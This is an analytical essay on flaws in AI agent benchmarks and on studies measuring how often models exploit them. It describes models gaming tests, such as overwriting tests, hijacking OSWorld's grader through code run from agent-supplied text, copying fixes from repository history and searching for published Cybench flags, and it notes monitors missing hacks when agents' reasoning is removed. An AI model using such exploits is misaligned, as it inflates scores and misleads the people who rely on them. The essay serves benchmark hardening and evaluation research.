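NetArena has three applications, and the exploit defeated the one that supplies 5,000 of its 5,030 tasks. If NetArena averaged the three applications' scores, the same exploit would raise the overall score by at most a third of the maximum.

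Wang and colleagues write that only AgentBench falls below 90%, but SkillsBench, at 79 of 88, is also just under. They attribute the nine misses to containers that failed to load, which would mean that the real exposure was higher. But they report the same 79 of 88 after a round of repairs, and there they attribute the nine misses to the repairs. Both explanations could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence for them to produce the same count.

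The discrepancy for Terminal-Bench is larger. Wang and colleagues' overview lists 89 tasks, the same number that Houlamy and colleagues count in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the account of the exploit reports 241. These can't be the same set of tasks, and the larger number may come from an earlier collection. The hack rate is 100% either way.

BenchJack's instructions allow the auditing agent to test an expensive benchmark on a sample of tasks, with one or two of each kind and at least five to ten overall. Wang and colleagues state that they used the full scope for their published results. For both versions of SWE-bench, they describe checking every task through the official pipeline. They are less specific about OSWorld, where they attribute the 369 passes to several exploits together, so the SWE-bench figures are better supported.

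Two of the exploits also seem to stretch the audit's rules. The rules forbid agents to download files to cheat, yet the MLE-bench exploit downloaded the public competition data. In WebArena, the scripted stand-in for the agent's model also answered the calls meant for the judging model, and a stand-in website returned the content the grader checked for. An ordinary agent controls neither the judge's answers nor the website. With the reference answers, it would probably have satisfied a real judge, but it might not have passed tasks that require changes to a real website. The true figure for WebArena could be some way below 812, although the exposed answers would still have affected a large part of the benchmark.

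### One task or all of them

Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. This is roughly what one would expect if a benchmark consists of shared software and a folder of separately written tasks. The audit found an average of about 22 flaws per benchmark, but the near-perfect scores came from one or two wide-reaching flaws in each.

The pattern may look slightly cleaner than it is, because BenchJack's scan lists flaws task by task unless they affect the whole benchmark. If the same careless line of code appears in 12 tasks, it could count as one flaw that affects 12 tasks or as 12 flaws that affect one task each, depending on how the auditor merges the entries.

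Some flaws reach many tasks but not all of them. Of WebArena's 812 tasks, 335 rely entirely on matching text, so loose matching reaches about 41% of them, or somewhat less if some of those 335 use a strict comparison. AgentBench's database flaw reached a third of the benchmark.

A flaw can also affect more tasks than any one exploit of it does. SWE-bench Pro contains projects in several programming languages, and the auditing agent needed different exploits for Python, Go and JavaScript. Each exploit worked on only part of the benchmark, but all three relied on the same flaw, which let submitted code influence the record of its own test results.

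### A defect in one task that exposed 369

In OSWorld, the agent operates a virtual desktop computer, and a grader on a separate host machine checks the result. One of the 369 tasks concerns the desktop's list of favourite applications. To grade it, the host requests the list from the virtual computer. The grader then runs the returned text as program code, although it only needs to read the text as a list.

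The agent controls the virtual computer, so it also controls the text. It can therefore run its own code on the grading machine and, from there, overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks. The defect is in the grading of one task, which is 0.3% of the benchmark, but it could change nearly all the results.

This reach depends on one grader handling many tasks in succession. If the evaluator started a fresh grading process on a clean machine for every task, the same defect would affect only the task it appears in. Task order also matters, because the exploit can change only later scores and earlier ones still stored where it can reach them.

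The other flaws in OSWorld together affected nearly as many tasks. For about 300 tasks, the grader relied on files or command output from the virtual computer, which the agent could fake. Another 30 tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader passed any agent that ended by declaring failure, whether or not it had tried. If these groups don't overlap, they cover about 330 tasks, or 89%, so most of the total doesn't depend on the defect in the favourites task.

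An audit of eight benchmarks that the same team reported in April 2026 shows how much such totals depend on the exploit. According to Buntz, the team's exploit agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them and about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants. It scored 73% on OSWorld, equivalent to about 269 of the 369 tasks, while the May paper reports 100% on that benchmark.

The team probably found a better exploit, since OSWorld is unlikely to have become so much weaker within weeks. Taking over the grader is the obvious candidate, though neither account confirms it. A hack rate measures what one auditor could exploit at one time. When it is below 100%, the remaining tasks may be sound, or the auditor may not have found a way to exploit them yet.

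### The same class with a different reach

Wang and colleagues argue that missing isolation tends to affect every task at once. They describe flaws that let untrusted input run as numerous but harder to generalise, because an auditor has to work out a separate exploit for each case.

This may be right as a general tendency, but their own results include exceptions. Running untrusted input was the main flaw in both NetArena, where it reached 5,000 tasks, and AgentBench, where it reached 300. It also allowed the takeover in OSWorld. Terminal-Bench has examples that fit the claim better. The tests for a number game and for a text-processing exercise each run something from the agent as code, and each defect is in that task's own tests.

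The benchmarks differ in where the grader runs the agent's text and how long the effects last. NetArena runs it in a shared process that then grades thousands of other answers. If that process had ended after each question, an agent would have had to repeat the exploit every time, but the flaw would still have reached every question because they all passed through the same faulty step. In OSWorld, a fresh process for each task would have limited the flaw's reach to a single task.

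Missing isolation can also affect a single task. One task in Terminal-Bench requires a program that works in two programming languages. Houlamy and colleagues found that its tests run the first version and then the second in the same environment, so the first can tamper with what the second test examines. SWE-bench Verified also has a shared environment, but this form of tampering is possible only because the Terminal-Bench task tests two languages in turn.

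The reach of loose matching varies in the same way. WebArena applies it to hundreds of tasks through shared code. One Terminal-Bench task asks for the number of tokens (word-like units of text) in a dataset, and its test checks only whether the right number appears somewhere in the agent's file. A file full of numbers would pass, but this trick wouldn't work on unrelated tasks. A flaw's class therefore gives only a first guess at how many tasks it affects.

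### Flaws that combine

Many of the exploits needed more than one flaw. FrontierSWE read the score from a file and let the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent could supply its own score on all 17 tasks. Reading the score from a file would be safe if only the grader could write to the folder, and sharing an environment would be less dangerous if the score came from somewhere else.

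Excessive permissions are the clearest example of a flaw that does little harm alone. They were not a major flaw in any of the ten benchmarks. But in AgentBench, the program that grades the database tasks had administrator rights and could control other containers on the host, so an exploit that changed a few scores could then have been used to take over the whole machine.

Zheng and colleagues have data on how such chains form in recorded runs. People labelled 456 runs from three benchmarks and divided the cheating into 419 episodes. The agent cheated without prompting in some runs and had been set up to cheat in others. In 110 episodes, the flaw that gave the agent an opportunity to cheat was different from the one that finally affected the score, and in 106 of those the two flaws were of different kinds.

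The chains also had a typical order. Flaws that let an agent see something it shouldn't were the first link 69 times and the last link four times. Flaws in where the score came from, or in how the grader handled errors, were first five times and last 77 times. In the most common sequence, which occurred 24 times, the agent changed something the grader relied on, and the score then came from an untrustworthy source. In another 21 cases, the same kind of change led to an error that the grader counted as a pass.

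An auditor who rates these flaws one at a time could easily underrate both flaws in such a chain. A writable folder looks harmless if the scoring seems sound, and a carelessly written error handler looks harmless if no agent can trigger the error.

A separate grading environment doesn't prevent every combination. In one mathematical task from Terminal-Bench 3, the agent had to write a proof that a program would check. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in its own environment, as good practice requires. But the agent's submission could include a setting that turned off part of the proof checker, and the grader applied that setting and accepted a false proof.

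An exploit that needs two flaws in the same task can affect only the tasks that have both. Suppose all 200 tasks in a benchmark give the agent unnecessary internet access, but only 30 have answers online. The combination then has a reach of 15%, even though the internet access alone has a reach of 100%. Cutting off the internet would protect all 30 tasks at once, whereas the published answers would have to be removed separately for each task. But an exploit that takes control of a grader shared by many tasks, as in OSWorld, can affect tasks that have no flaw of their own.

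## Can a flaw distort every task when no agent exploits it?

Yes. If a grader accepts empty answers or misreads correct ones, or if the harness stops agents before they can finish, scores will be wrong even when every agent is honestly trying to do its task. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a share a of failed attempts. The expected change in the score is

r × a × (1 − p)

This is the earlier formula for an exploit that always works, with a in place of u, the share of runs in which the agent uses the flaw. If agents never find the flaw or choose not to use it, u is zero, but a depends on the grader and on what wrong answers look like. Exploitability is therefore irrelevant, and a flaw with a reach of 100% affects scores from the first run.

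Such a flaw changes the ranking of models only if it affects some of them more than others. In most of the cases below, it did or probably could.

### Passing by doing nothing

In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The grader compares the company's database after the conversation with the state it should be in, and in some tasks it also looks for certain text in the agent's replies. Some requests are deliberately impossible to grant. For example, a customer might want a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The database stays unchanged whether the agent does this or never looks anything up.

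Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that stops immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had passed 35% of the airline tasks and so ranked below the agent that did nothing. The flaw affects many tasks but not all, because the tasks share a grading method that goes wrong only where the correct final state is the same as the starting state.

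Zhu and colleagues call this an overestimate of 38%, but that is the most the flaw can add, because an agent that checks the ticket and refuses the refund deserves to pass. How much a real agent gains depends on how it fails. An agent that crashes or gets confused still passes the impossible tasks, while one that wrongly issues the refund fails them. The flaw therefore favours passive agents over active ones that make mistakes. This could also change how real models rank, though the study doesn't measure that.

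### A judge that accepts too much

In the extreme case, a grader never reads the answer. Wang and colleagues address this with two items in their checklist for benchmark builders. Every category of task should have some check of the answer's content before it is scored, and builders should confirm that the grader calls its validation functions, since code can define a check and never run it.

A grader can also read every answer and still be too lenient. *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 886 tasks based on images, videos and documents from factories, warehouses and shops. One task is to check whether anyone in a picture is missing a safety vest. A language model compares each answer with the reference answer, using a method adapted from WebArena. The original method sometimes failed correct answers for being much longer than the reference. The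 adapted method passes a long answer if it contains the required information.

The new judge seldom rejects correct answers, but Takahashi and colleagues report that it often accepts wrong ones. For numerical answers, half the credit depends on the judge's verdict and half on how close the number is to the correct value. A verdict of "partially correct" earns the judge's full half, so a badly wrong number can still score 0.5 if the judge accepts it.

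The published scores run from 0.35 for GPT-4o to 0.52 for GPT-5.2, and the true ones are probably lower. Takahashi and colleagues don't estimate how much lower, or say whether the models are ranked correctly. Equal leniency towards every model would leave the ranking unchanged, as in Lee and colleagues' example. But a model that lists many possible safety violations is more likely to include the right ones, so the rule may favour models that write more. Takahashi and colleagues suggest having the judge check each item in a list separately.

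### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The τ-bench result comes from a wider study in which Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They looked at the benchmarks that eight large AI providers had used in model releases between January 2024 and March 2025, along with some that had won academic awards. They based the checklist on 17 popular agent benchmarks, earlier reports of problems and their own experience building benchmarks. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They then applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each check a benchmark met, and ran experiments to estimate the effect of some of the problems.

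Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table gives the main estimates. In a separate case study, Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites.

| Benchmark | Design error | Estimated effect | Needs an exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Impossible tasks pass if nothing changes | Up to 38 points too high | No |
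| KernelBench | Tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | 31 points too high | No |
| CVE-Bench | For one type of attack, the grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high | No |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and a judge that accepts empty replies to unanswerable questions | 1.4% to 5.2% too high | No |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Graders depend on live websites that have since changed | 28 points too low | No |
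| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | A score of 100% without solving anything | Yes |

KernelBench can pass faulty programs even when no agent cheats. Agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and the grader runs them on random inputs. A program that works only for one arrangement of data in memory will pass if the tests never try another. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on programs that another team had published. All the programs came from that team's system, so the 31-point figure may not apply to other agents.

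The 28-point estimate for OSWorld is probably too high. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, or 28%. The score on those 46 tasks would be 28 points too low only if the agent could otherwise have passed all 13, and it was far from perfect on the rest of the benchmark. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, 13 broken ones can lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

The checklist also missed exploitable flaws. Zhu and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in the implementations of SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld, and judged that WebArena's agents could not access the files containing the answers. Wang and colleagues later exploited all four benchmarks. A review that catches errors affecting honest agents can evidently overlook ways for an agent to exploit the benchmark.

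### Correct answers that the grader misreads

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared thousands of freely available models on several tests. One of these, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. The prompt included five worked examples, each ending with a sentence that gave the final answer in fixed wording, and models had to end their answers the same way. The grader extracted the answer from that sentence, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference answer.

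Each of these steps rejected some correct answers. When a model put its answer in a box, a common convention in mathematics, the grader often found no answer. It couldn't convert some intervals, matrices and percentages. Even when it extracted and converted an answer, it might treat 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of replacing the grader, a three-line code change, and re-scoring all 3,751 models. Models gained 4.66 points on average, or about 61 problems, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. If the new grader is right, the old one had been rejecting more than half of the Qwen models' correct answers and nearly two-thirds of DeepSeek's.

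These differences changed the order of the models. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. In the overall ranking, which combined MATH-Hard with other tests, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. The flaw applied to every problem in MATH-Hard, but the number of points a model lost depended on how it had learned to write its answers, so the average gain of 4.66 points is a poor measure of the damage.

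Some of the low scores were fair if the test was supposed to measure following a format as well as mathematics. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked the leaderboard's maintainers about a Qwen model's low mathematics score and passed on another user's observation that the grader was counting correct answers as invalid. The maintainers replied that such models don't follow the format shown in the examples. Hugging Face later considered these low scores a problem for anyone who wanted to know how good a model was at mathematics. The failures to convert or compare answers are harder to defend, because they also penalised models that had used the right format.

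Similar errors still occur with agents, as in the airline benchmark that Liu examined in 2026, where the harness counted ungraded conversations as failures.

### Limits on time and memory

An agent needs memory, processing power and time, and the harness usually limits all three. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark comes with recommended resources. Anthropic's system stopped a task's container if it exceeded them even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed temporary overruns. Up to 6% of tasks were failing on Anthropic's system because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

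Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same harness, under six resource settings ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Scores differed by 6 points in total, but the difference did not build up evenly across the settings.

Raising the limit from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to three times that amount made the benchmark more reliable. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the score changed by no more than random noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, the benchmark became easier. The score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory let the agent install large software packages and run demanding tests, so it solved tasks it could not have solved before.

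The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Giving agents five times as much memory on 227 of its tasks raised the score by 1.54 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that, in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the score from a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was chosen. That variation could easily hide the memory effect in a single run, and more runs wouldn't remove the effect.

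It is less certain whether such limits change the order of models. On a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing the standard data-science packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. Anthropic found that more resources helped each of its own models that it tested, but by different amounts, and it has not rigorously tested other companies' models. A change of order is therefore plausible, but the study doesn't demonstrate one. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings.

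For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate resources and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does, so even a generous limit that applies to every model can affect one more than another. Claude Sonnet 5 also exceeds its output length limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

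A resource limit can be a reasonable way to reward efficiency, but it misleads readers who don't know about it or who compare scores from systems with different limits. It is also harder to correct afterwards than a bad grader. Evaluators who have kept an agent's work can grade it again with better code, but they can't know what the agent would have done with more memory. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect this difference. The first number changes when evaluators must run the agents again, and the second when they only need to regrade existing runs.

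### The null-agent test

A simple check is to run a null agent, a program that submits an empty answer or stops immediately, on every task through the normal harness. It should score zero. In Wang and colleagues' checklist, any higher score on a task means there is a gap in its scoring logic. The tasks the agent passes also suggest how far the flaw reaches. If it passes all of them, the fault is probably in shared code. If it passes one group, the builders can look for what those tasks have in common, such as τ-bench's impossible requests.

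The test takes little effort, yet Zhu and colleagues found no reported results for a trivial agent in nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed. The exception was GAIA, which reported how well a search engine did.

A do-nothing agent's score of zero is only weak evidence that a grader is sound. Zhu and colleagues report that such an agent scores 0% on BIRD, the database benchmark, and say that this confirms the rigour of the evaluation. But they also report that 11.65% of the reference queries in a sample of 500 were wrong. An empty answer doesn't match a wrong reference any better than a right one, so the zero doesn't reveal these errors. Similarly, KernelBench's tests could reject an empty program and still accept one that works only for some inputs.

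The test also fails to reveal most exploits. An empty patch leaves the bug in place and should fail every task in SWE-bench Verified, yet Wang and colleagues' exploit passed them all. MLE-bench's grader doesn't count a scoring error as a failure, but an empty file would probably fail an earlier format check and never reach the faulty code. A file in the right format with unsuitable values would reach it, and an honest agent could submit one by accident.

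Different trivial agents also expose different flaws. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the silent agent on τ-bench with one that replied with all the data it could find, the pass rate rose from 38% to 40% on the airline tasks and from 6% to 9.6% on the shop tasks. Any agent that declares failure passes OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks, but an agent that says nothing would probably fail them. To find such flaws, builders need to try several trivial answers, including silence, a refusal, a fixed guess and a very long reply.

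A null agent can't reveal false fails, because it never produces correct work for the grader to reject. One way to look for them is to submit a known correct solution to every task and see which ones fail. Zhu and colleagues found that six of their ten benchmarks had solutions suitable for this. But a reference solution is usually in a form the grader accepts, and it probably runs within the limits the builders had in mind. It might well have passed the old MATH-Hard grader. Finding that kind of error requires reading the rejected answers of several different models, as the user who noticed the problem with Qwen had done.

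## How often do AI agents use the flaws that are open to them?

How often agents exploit flaws depends on the model, the flaw and what the agent knows about the grader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 exploited a flaw on about three-quarters of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed. Its successor, Fable 5.1, did so on about one in nine of the tasks it passed. The exploit that Wang and colleagues built for the same benchmark passed every task.

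These figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues measured the most credit a benchmark gives to a purpose-built exploit. Other researchers tell an agent to cheat and see what it finds by itself. Still others let agents do their tasks normally, then study the records. Only normal runs can show u, the share of runs in which an agent uses a flaw, and without u nobody can calculate how much an exploitable flaw raised a published score.

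*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* argues for auditing runs, because the records show which opportunities to cheat the models took, while a scan of the code shows only which ones exist. Wang and colleagues object that such audits come too late, because a flaw can go unnoticed until a model exploits it. Both points seem right, since a scan is better for deciding what to fix before release and an audit is better for deciding whether to believe a score.

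### Attacks with and without sight of the grader

Wang and colleagues' tool, which could read the grader's code, broke nearly every Terminal-Bench task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports that attacking agents that could not read this code broke only 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe the attacks behind that result in *Terminal Wrench*. They gave each task to three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with an added instruction to pass the grader without solving the task as intended. A judging model then separated hacks from honest solutions. Of the 3,632 hacks, 2,243 (62%) involved hollow implementations, programs that pass the tests but do no real work. Only 428 involved replacing or altering installed programs, the kind of tampering that every task in Terminal-Bench is vulnerable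 to. At least some of those 428 altered a tool the task was about, not one the grader needed.

An agent that can't see the grader's code can still guess what a test for its task would check and produce only that. To tamper with the grading itself, it has to know or guess which programs the grader will run. Attackers without the code therefore tend to find flaws in single tasks, while auditors with the code also find flaws in shared software.

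Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of this information in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They gave three models three attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks under several conditions, and told the models to cheat in all of them. In one condition they also gave the models written descriptions of eight known exploits, and in another they gave them the grader's source code instead. The table shows the share of tasks that each model broke at least once.

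| Attacking model | Instruction to cheat only | With eight known exploits | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

Seeing the code took Gemini 3.1 Pro from about a third of the tasks to nearly all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the attackers in the *Hardening* study, so missing information probably explains much of that study's low figure. But Claude Opus 5 broke 87% of the tasks without seeing the code, so the age of the attacking models matters too. (The sets of tasks also differ. Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that a weaker model could solve honestly.)

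All eight descriptions concern programs that the agent and the grader share. When Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a separate environment, attackers with these descriptions broke only 5% to 28% of the tasks, but attackers who could read the grader's code still broke 87% to 99%. The shared environment is therefore only part of the reason an auditor can break almost everything in Terminal-Bench. Almost every task also had a weakness in its own tests or in the files that the harness passed to the grader, and an attacker who could read the code could usually find it.

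Some flaws are very hard to find without the grader's code. KernelBench scores an agent's program by how many times faster it runs than a reference program. On one task, the agent's code could slow down the reference, which made the agent's program look fast. In the *Hardening* study, no agent found this flaw in 49 attempts without the grader's code, but agents that could read the code exploited it twice.

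### Three counts of the same attacks

Researchers have published three counts of the tasks that these attacks broke. Bercovich and colleagues reported 331 in April 2026. The *Hardening* paper reported 323 of 1,968 (16%) in June, and Zeng and colleagues reported 409 of 1,860 (22%) in October.

The total fell from 1,968 to 1,860 because the five collections of tasks overlap. The original Terminal-Bench shares 88 tasks with version 2.0 and 20 with another collection, and the new total counts each shared task once. The June paper removed duplicates from the broken tasks but not from the total, so its rate should have been about 17%.

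The rise from 323 to 409 broken tasks is more puzzling, because both papers describe the same three attacking models, the same 4,848 passing runs and the same 3,632 hacks. Both also count 238 broken tasks in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. The whole increase is in the Terminal-Bench family, which went from 85 broken tasks to 171. In version 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks.

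According to Bercovich and colleagues, all 3,632 hacks belong to their 331 tasks. The October count of 409 tasks therefore probably includes successes from other runs. These may come from the first round of more than 40,000 attempts described in the April paper, but this is a guess. A count of 47 is plausible given how easily newer models break Terminal-Bench tasks, but 13 is the better-documented figure for what the spring 2026 models found.

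### From an exposed shortcut to a misleading score

None of these attacks shows what agents do when nobody tells them to cheat. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of runs, called traces, from 15 benchmarks. They use the chain described earlier, in which a benchmark exposes a shortcut, an agent exploits it, and the score misleads. They measure the last step with what they call the mislead gap:

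G = S_exploit − S_intended

This is the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. For false passes, it equals e − p in the earlier formula.

Their tool, HackDetect, first searches a trace for events that might matter, such as an agent reading a file that should have been private. A judging model then checks each event against the rules of the task and records whether the agent ignored the shortcut, came across it passively, used it, or built something around it. A trace counts as positive only if there is evidence that the agent's score depended on the shortcut or that the grader gave credit for invalid work.

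Most of the positive traces came from two benchmarks. On Frontier Science, 331 of 494 traces (67.0%) were positive, mostly because agents had found the paper a problem came from and copied its solution. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 (66.7%) were positive. On all the other benchmarks combined, 76 of 1,855 (about 4%) were positive. That rate is probably too high as an estimate of ordinary use, because five of the sets consisted of traces already selected as suspicious. Without those sets, the rate falls to 21 of 1,377 (1.5%).

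The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 passing runs out of 960, so the positive traces make up about a third of all runs. In a test on 53 hand-labelled traces, the detector missed 9 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from the source, and wrongly flagged two others.

The gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 mentioned earlier come from five cases. One is the copied solutions in Frontier Science, and another is the empty submission in WildClawBench. Two more come from EdgeBench, whose builders had published scores with and without a shortcut. The fifth is a test that Shao and colleagues built themselves, in which an agent had to work out which variables cause which others. The data listed the variables in causal order, and using that order raised the score from 0.02 to 0.64.

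The range describes how much a shortcut adds to a run's score when an agent uses it, so it does not mean that benchmark scores are typically 45 to 100 points too high. For example, a gap of 0.6 in 1.5% of runs would add less than one point to an average score.

Audits of traces can also miss cheating when the traces are incomplete. Bercovich and colleagues tested a monitoring model on their collection of hacks. When they allowed it to flag 5% of honest runs by mistake, it caught 82% of the hacks. After they removed the agents' written reasoning and commentary, it caught only 44%.

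### Cybench, from 0.3% to 37.1%

Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The puzzles come from past competitions, and people have published solutions to many of them online. An agent with internet access could look up these solutions, so this flaw affects many of the tasks.

Estimates of how often agents use the flaws open to them differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The lowest estimate comes from NIST's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman), which looked for successful solutions that were due to cheating. *Every Model Cheats* reports NIST's result as about 0.3% of logs. It also cites an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues whose estimate falls between the two.

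| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Successes due to cheating, as a lower bound | All logs | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 16 successes that relied on published solutions or overwritten tests | 464 successes | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 78 passes with any sign of cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| The same study | The same 78 passes | 506 runs | 15.4% |
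| The same study | 167 runs with an attempt to cheat, successful or not | 506 runs | 33.0% |

Part of the difference arises because NIST divides by all logs, including failures. Calculated the same way, the Dreadnode figure is 15.4%, which is still about 50 times as high as NIST's.

NIST and the Dreadnode study tested different models. NIST identified four cases, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3. It found none involving older or weaker models such as GPT-4o. The Dreadnode study tested 22 models, including much newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

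Dreadnode's conditions also made cheating easier. It gave every agent tools for searching the web and reading pages, and its baseline instructions didn't mention cheating. Agents searched the web in 161 of the 167 runs with a cheating attempt. By contrast, the agents NIST caught had used their coding tools to get online. Dreadnode also defined cheating more broadly, counting any search that named the competition or the puzzle, even if the agent found no solution. It used only the 23 medium-difficulty puzzles.

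Kouremetis and colleagues treat every pass that shows a sign of cheating as unearned. This lowers the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%, and they attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. That overstates the effect of cheating, because an agent that looks up a solution might have solved the puzzle anyway.

In their own experiment, they repeated the runs with a standard instruction not to search for the solution or read the flag from the system's files. The 21 models with valid runs in both conditions passed 205 puzzles without the instruction and 204 with it. Passes with signs of cheating fell from 75 to 30, while clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 passes without the instruction, 11 of them with signs of cheating, and 20 with it, all clean.

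A fairer estimate compares the original score with the share of puzzles that models solved legitimately when told not to cheat. That share was 36.0% with the standard instruction and 34.4% with a more threatening one, so cheating probably added around six or seven points to the average score. This figure is approximate because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four puzzles out of 23.

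Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run similar tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five. This is limited evidence about scores, because a model that cheats in only 1% of runs will very likely cheat at least once in several hundred runs.

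### Answers left in the project history

Software projects keep a record of every past change. A benchmark built from an old bug should cut this record off before the bug was fixed. If the builders leave the later changes in, the agent can look up the human programmer's fix. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, copied fixes from repository history in this way. This mistake in preparing a benchmark's projects could affect every task.

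*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a September 2026 study by the company Scale AI, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A pass is unearned if the agent got credit without properly solving the task. The study counts an unearned pass as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly used an improper method and that the method affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. Other unearned passes may just reflect a weak grader.

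One judging model classified each run, and another tried to overturn its decision. Two of the study's authors also labelled 39 runs independently. They agreed on all three categories in 31 cases, and the automated judges gave the same answer in all 31. The eight disagreements suggest that careless work is hard to distinguish from deliberate cheating.

The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro. Each company's models ran on a different sample of tasks with a different harness, so only results for models from the same company are comparable.

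| Model | Tasks | Passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Remaining passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Fable 5.1 scored much lower than Fable 5 (51% against 74%) but passed far more tasks without a detected problem (46% against 19%). Fable 5 had only 13 such passes, but it might also have solved many of the 39 tasks it passed with a detected problem if the shortcuts had been closed. Nobody reran those tasks to find out, so the flaws could have added anywhere from 0 to 56 points to its score. An agent that perfectly exploited a flaw affecting every task would have passed all 70, but Fable 5 failed 18.

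The study's headline rates use only tasks that all the compared models from a company had passed, or the subset that the newest model also passed. By this measure, violations rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Part of the fall is due to the method, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%.

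A bigger uncertainty is whether every model had the same access to the shortcuts. Most of the decline was in the use of project history, which the study recorded 84 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and once for GPT-6 Astra across all five benchmarks. However, the runs came from existing evaluations with different settings for history and internet access. If some of the newer runs had the history removed, their low rates would be weak evidence of how the models behave. The study acknowledges this and does not attribute the decline to better-behaved models.

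Violations were far less common on the other four benchmarks. Of the 196 tasks with a violation, 138 (70%) were in SWE-bench Pro. On MCP Atlas, which tests the use of external tools, no model's violation rate exceeded 4% on the matched tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 13% and every other model stayed below 5%, even though an informed attacker could easily break Terminal-Bench 2.0. This supports the idea that one flaw affecting many tasks can cause most of the violations in ordinary runs, but it is hard to predict from a scan which flaw that will be.

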